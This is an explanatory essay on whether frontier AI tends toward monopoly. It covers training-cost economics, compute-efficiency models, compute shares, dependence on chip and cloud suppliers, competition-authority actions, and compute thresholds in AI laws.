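An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Local water supply is the usual example, because a second set of pipes would be a waste. Frontier AI is partly like this, because when two laboratories train similar models, each pays for nearly the same thing.

The market can still support several firms if its gross profit, meaning revenue minus the cost of serving, covers the fixed costs of all of them. Suppose an industry has a gross profit of $60 billion and each firm has fixed costs of $15 billion, which leaves room for four. If each firm's fixed costs triple every year, the number of firms the market can support changes like this:

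| Growth of the industry's gross profit | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold a year | 4 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Threefold a year | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fourfold a year | 4 | 5.3 | 7.1 | 9.5 |

Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether costs or expected profits would grow faster. In 2026, revenue at least kept pace with compute spending. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate rose 3.5-fold in about eight months, while their compute spending was growing three- to fourfold a year. A lab can also keep competing at a loss if a wealthy parent company can cover its losses, as Google and Meta can.

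Opinions on this question have already had to change once. Vipra and Korinek's *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) reported that GPT-4 had a significant technological lead and OpenAI had most of the sales. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4 in a popular ranking based on users' votes. xAI had reached the top three 17 months after Elon Musk founded it. Users preferred the best model to the second best only 55 percent of the time.

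Such close competition may not last. When rivals sell nearly identical products, they tend to undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of one more sale. Economists call this Bertrand competition. No firm then recovers the cost of training, and the weaker ones have to leave, merge or find something different to sell. Korinek and Vipra think rising costs contributed to three 2024 deals in which Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired much of the staff of the start-ups Inflection, Adept and Character.ai, respectively.

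Korinek and Vipra also worry that the market could tip, as markets for search and social media did after years of costly rivalry. One reason they find this less likely for AI is that a ChatGPT user gains almost nothing when someone else joins. However, data from users improve a model a little, and habit keeps customers from switching. AI also has an additional force toward tipping, since a laboratory can use its best model to build the next one. If two laboratories start out equal and one progresses twice as fast, its lead grows every year by a year's worth of the slower one's progress. METR's estimate that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration makes this the most worrying of the forces they list, though several laboratories now have models that can do such work.

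No single company has taken over the market so far. In 2023, OpenAI's products and Microsoft's, which used OpenAI's models, took 69 percent of spending on generative AI, and Anthropic was too small to be listed separately. By August 2026, Anthropic's revenue run rate was well above OpenAI's. A small group of rivals with changing leaders fits this evidence better than a monopoly. The group is much smaller than the 16 laboratories of 2024 would suggest, because few of them can pay for today's frontier models.

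### What cheaper training does for two unequal firms

Better compute efficiency can make training affordable to more developers and still leave the richest firms ahead. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) explains this through two effects. More developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer gets better performance from its existing budget (the performance effect).

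Suppose a small firm spends $100 million on each training run and a large one spends $1 billion. If methods improve threefold a year and chips do 1.49 times as much per dollar, efficiency rises tenfold in about 18 months. Starting from a reducible loss of 0.25 for the small firm, the 2022 scaling law gives:

| Time | Efficiency | Small firm's reducible loss | Large firm's reducible loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
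| Start | 1× | 0.250 | 0.175 | 0.075 |
| 18 months | 10× | 0.175 | 0.123 | 0.052 |
| 3 years | 100× | 0.123 | 0.086 | 0.037 |

After 18 months, the small firm can train a model as good as the large firm's original one, but the large firm has moved on. If some valuable skill appears at a reducible loss of 0.15, the large firm reaches it after about 8 months and has it to itself for the next 18. (The lag is longer than the ten months calculated earlier for a tenfold gap because neither firm raises its spending here.)

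The value of that lead depends on how the model is used. Pilz and colleagues point to tasks with a performance ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, which software solved in the early 2000s. Once a model does such a task well enough, further improvement is useless and small firms catch up. In contests such as financial trading or lawsuits, a slightly better firm can win most of the reward, so a small lead stays valuable.

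Their model assumes that all firms keep their spending constant and get new methods at the same time, though they acknowledge that neither is true in practice. Large developers have raised their spending much faster than others and keep some discoveries to themselves, so the real gap is probably wider than the table shows. Small firms can narrow it by renting a better AI model or building on one with open weights, but the analysis leaves out both options.

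The access effect shows clearly in prices. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered to match it for a tenth of that. Prices for using models have fallen too. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI cut its price for a given amount of output by 92 percent within 20 months of GPT-4's release, or at least 4.5-fold a year, while also improving the model. That fall may partly reflect thinner profit margins, so it probably overstates the gain in efficiency.

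### The case that small budgets catch up

In the table above, the gap in loss halves in three years even though the budgets stay tenfold apart. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that this happens even when the richer developer keeps spending more. (Gundlach also led the study of algorithmic progress described earlier.) Their "meek" developer always spends $1,000 on training. The leader starts with $1,000 too, but multiplies its budget by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit equally from better chips (1.4-fold a year) and better methods (2.8-fold a year). With A = 1,070, α = 0.155 and a starting compute C₀ of 10^20 FLOP, the difference in loss after t years is

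A × (3.9^t × C₀)^(−α) − A × (14^t × C₀)^(−α)

where 3.9 is the yearly growth in the meek developer's effective compute and 14 is the leader's. Working this out gives:

| Year | Leader's budget | Meek developer's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
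| 15 | $195 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The leader's advantage peaks after just over three years and then shrinks, because the leader has little loss left to remove. With Kaplan's 2020 exponent instead of the newer one, it peaks after about ten years.

Gundlach and colleagues expect faster convergence for people who only use models. They assume that the price of a given capability falls ninefold a year, the slowest of several estimates. When prices fall tenfold, a user can run a model ten times as large for the same money, and under Chinchilla's rule such a model takes a hundred times as much compute to train. Users with a fixed budget can therefore soon afford the best model available.

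In the model, the gap between the meek developer and the leader eventually shrinks when measured as a difference in loss, but grows when measured as a ratio of reducible loss or in years. By year 10, the difference in loss has more than halved from its peak, but the meek developer's reducible loss is seven times the leader's, and in year 15 it is 19 times. The meek developer is nearly five years behind the leader in year 10 and over seven years behind in year 15.

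The leader keeps its advantage longer on tasks with many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a hundred-step task without error 37 percent of the time, while an agent that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time succeeds 90 percent of the time. Gundlach and colleagues find the same pattern when they require several correct test answers in a row, with large developers keeping their advantage longer as the number of required answers rises.

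The paper itself raises the most important objection. Its argument assumes that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text, which a small model can eventually do nearly as well as a large one. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data change what a model learns, and the paper describes its conclusions as uncertain in those cases. It also notes that small differences in loss can matter greatly in mathematics or in contests between opponents. These doubts have become more serious since 2025, because reinforcement learning now accounts for large differences between models with nearly equal loss.

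In their data, models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens were catching up with the best models at any price, but the gap between open models of a fixed size and the best ones seemed constant or growing. They consider the second comparison inconclusive, partly because a model's size doesn't reliably indicate how much compute went into it.

Even if cheap models came to serve users as well as frontier models do, the large laboratories might keep their power. The same company may sell both, and its customers would depend on it as before. Such convergence weakens the large laboratories only if others can train comparable models themselves or download them, as they can download DeepSeek's and Moonshot's.

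### Shares of the world's compute

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the industry had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Some were still waiting for installation. If installation took three months, about 16 million were running, and if it took six, about 12 million. Combining these totals with the September estimates for the five American laboratories, which add up to 6.1 million, gives:

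| World total assumed | Five laboratories | OpenAI and Anthropic alone |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 51% | 24% |
| 16 million | 38% | 18% |
| 20 million | 31% | 15% |

The five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest went to other language-model developers, recommender systems, and models for images, biology and robotics, among other uses.

How concentrated these shares look depends on how the market is defined. Competition authorities often use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. Among the five laboratories alone, the index is about 2,200, and the 2023 US merger guidelines classify anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. If shares are instead measured against 16 million H100-equivalents, the five contribute only about 325 points, and many small users would add little to that. *Artificial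 Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, cites economists who warn against inferring market power from such shares, since efficient firms also grow large by winning customers.

Shares of the world's compute may change quickly. In a hypothetical scenario from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 percent within five. If their share grew by only 10 percent a year, it would take about seven years to double.

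Anthropic was probably still gaining share of the world's compute in 2026, since its compute spending was growing much faster than global chip capacity. It is less clear that OpenAI's share was growing, because its spending was growing only slightly faster than capacity and the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30 percent by May.

Once the leaders use most of the world's compute, their supply can't grow faster than the world's total. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling compute every year would then require investment to more than double annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Three doublings would bring investment to $8 trillion, which is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Otherwise the leaders' compute growth must slow, which would give smaller developers a better chance of keeping up.

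### The companies behind the laboratories

Concentration is much greater among the suppliers. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for data-centre GPUs. That estimate excludes Google's and Amazon's chips, which Anthropic uses for much of its work, so it overstates how much the laboratories depend on Nvidia. But a laboratory that switches to those chips still depends on TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips for all three companies, and TSMC depends on ASML in the Netherlands for its most advanced machines.

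Cloud companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic used in 2025, and they collect a share of sales in addition to rent. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic reportedly gives them about half of its gross margin on Claude sales through their platforms, and these payments came to $360 million in 2025. Google and Amazon also invest in Anthropic and sell their own models. A company in this position could favour its own models by charging a rival more for compute or making the rival wait for it.

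Korinek and Vipra thought Microsoft might use its exclusive contract as OpenAI's cloud provider to "strangle" OpenAI. OpenAI has since signed contracts with several other providers, including Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. Suppliers also depend on laboratories. Nvidia told investors that a meaningful part of its revenue came from one AI company's purchases through the cloud, and Epoch AI thinks this company was almost certainly OpenAI. A laboratory that large can bargain with its suppliers over terms that a start-up has to accept.

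Owning the whole chain also brings a legitimate cost advantage. SemiAnalysis estimates that Google can serve a model on its own TPUs about 15 percent more cheaply than an outside buyer can on the same chip. This makes vertical integration hard to judge, because it can lower prices for customers while weakening the rivals whose competition would keep prices low.

### Universities

Universities have much less compute than companies, and they are losing researchers partly because of it. Korinek and Vipra report that 21 percent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2004 and 73 percent in 2022. Companies pay more, but researchers also want enough chips to test their ideas. As they leave, fewer remain to train the people any new competitor would have to hire.

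The access effect helps universities repeat what companies did a few years earlier, and much useful science needs only small models. Questions about the frontier are harder for universities to answer. Gundlach's MIT team, for example, had to extrapolate from very small models to study algorithmic progress at the frontier. Academics therefore find it hard to check a laboratory's claim that a method works at scale, or to develop methods that work only at scale.

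Korinek and Vipra suggest more public money for university research, through schemes such as the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives academics access to computing. Such schemes can pay for medium-sized experiments, but a frontier training run would cost a university hundreds of millions of dollars. Public funding near its present scale will therefore support independent research without creating a rival to the large laboratories.

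### What competition authorities have done

Competition authorities began to study the market soon after ChatGPT appeared. In July 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US Department of Justice, the European Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) warned in a joint statement that a few firms might control chips, data and skilled staff, extend their power from older markets into AI, or use partnerships to avoid competing.

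In January 2024, the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. Its staff reported a year later that the deals gave the cloud companies rights to a share of the laboratories' revenue and, in some cases, a say in their decisions. The deals also required the laboratories to spend much of the invested money on their investors' clouds. The staff thought the deals could make it harder for laboratories to switch cloud providers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about a competitor, but they didn't conclude that anyone had broken the law.

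Merger rules fit these arrangements poorly, as British decisions show. In 2024 the CMA decided that it had no power to review Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic as mergers, and in March 2025 it decided the same about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. It did treat Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff as a merger, but approved it because Inflection was a weak competitor.

Authorities have gone further against cloud companies and older monopolies. In July 2025 a CMA inquiry recommended that the regulator consider special rules for Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing. In November the European Commission began investigating whether to regulate the two companies' cloud services as gatekeepers. An American judge had earlier found that Google illegally monopolised search, and in September 2025 he barred it from exclusive distribution deals, including for its Gemini app. The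 Justice Department had by then dropped its demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies such as Anthropic.

These measures can keep a supplier from shutting out a laboratory or a platform from forcing its own model on users, but they don't change the basic cost of training a frontier model. Korinek and Vipra also consider making companies share research results, which would help smaller laboratories more directly, but they note that this could conflict with safety. A rule that made Anthropic publish its methods, for example, would also help careless developers.

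### Laws that count operations

Some AI laws depend on the field being concentrated. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that lawmakers chose training compute as a test because large runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, so regulators can track the few companies that carry them out and leave everyone else alone. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, though the European Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities.

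Two forecasts from 2025 suggested that compute thresholds would soon cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 models above 10^26 by 2026 and over 200 by 2030.

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests the opposite problem. A fixed threshold can cover many wasteful models and still miss a few excellent ones. Training compute has also become a weaker proxy for capability since the EU drafted its law. At that time, according to Epoch AI, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute and predicted capability fairly well. Distillation and synthetic data now improve models using computation that the legal count may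 leave out.

Under California's law, a company becomes a "frontier developer" by training one model above the compute threshold. If the largest Claude models exceed it, as Vladimir Nesov thinks, Anthropic is covered. But the law requires a published report only for models above the threshold, so Anthropic wouldn't have to publish one for a Claude model below it. A developer whose models all stayed below the threshold would have no duties under the law, however capable those models were.

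Anthropic has been calling for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers since June 2026, according to 机器之心. If methods improve threefold a year, developers will need about 10^25 FLOP in two years to match a model that takes 10^26 today. The proposed threshold would therefore cover models of that quality for about two years longer than the present, higher one.

The proposal became controversial in October, when a federal bill drafted by Anthropic leaked. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that the bill's 10^25 FLOP threshold would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups. A training run of that size costs about $16 million at 35 percent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, which many start-ups can afford. Compliance would also be a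 fixed cost, which large firms can bear more easily than small ones. California avoids much of this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

Safety advocates attacked the draft for other reasons. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised changes. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs as saying that the draft put the company's published policy proposals into legal language and left out some things the company wanted.

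Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on the law's purpose. A threshold meant to cover every model with some dangerous skill has to fall as the access effect reduces the compute needed for that skill, while one meant to cover only the most capable models of the day has to rise with the largest training runs. Kumar and Manning calculate that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run so far would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But as that threshold rose, it would stop covering new models that matched older regulated ones, just as more people became able to train them. Some dangerous models would fall below any of these thresholds. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, took only about 10^20 FLOP, and that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

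*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends updating the thresholds regularly and combining them with other measures. Pretraining loss is one candidate, but Kaplan warns that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. Kaplan would add measures of what the finished model can do and how much it speeds up AI research. Regulators could use such tests instead of guessing capability from compute, but they would still have to find out which models to test. Caputo expects finding them to become harder if more companies learn to build frontier models without enormous training runs.
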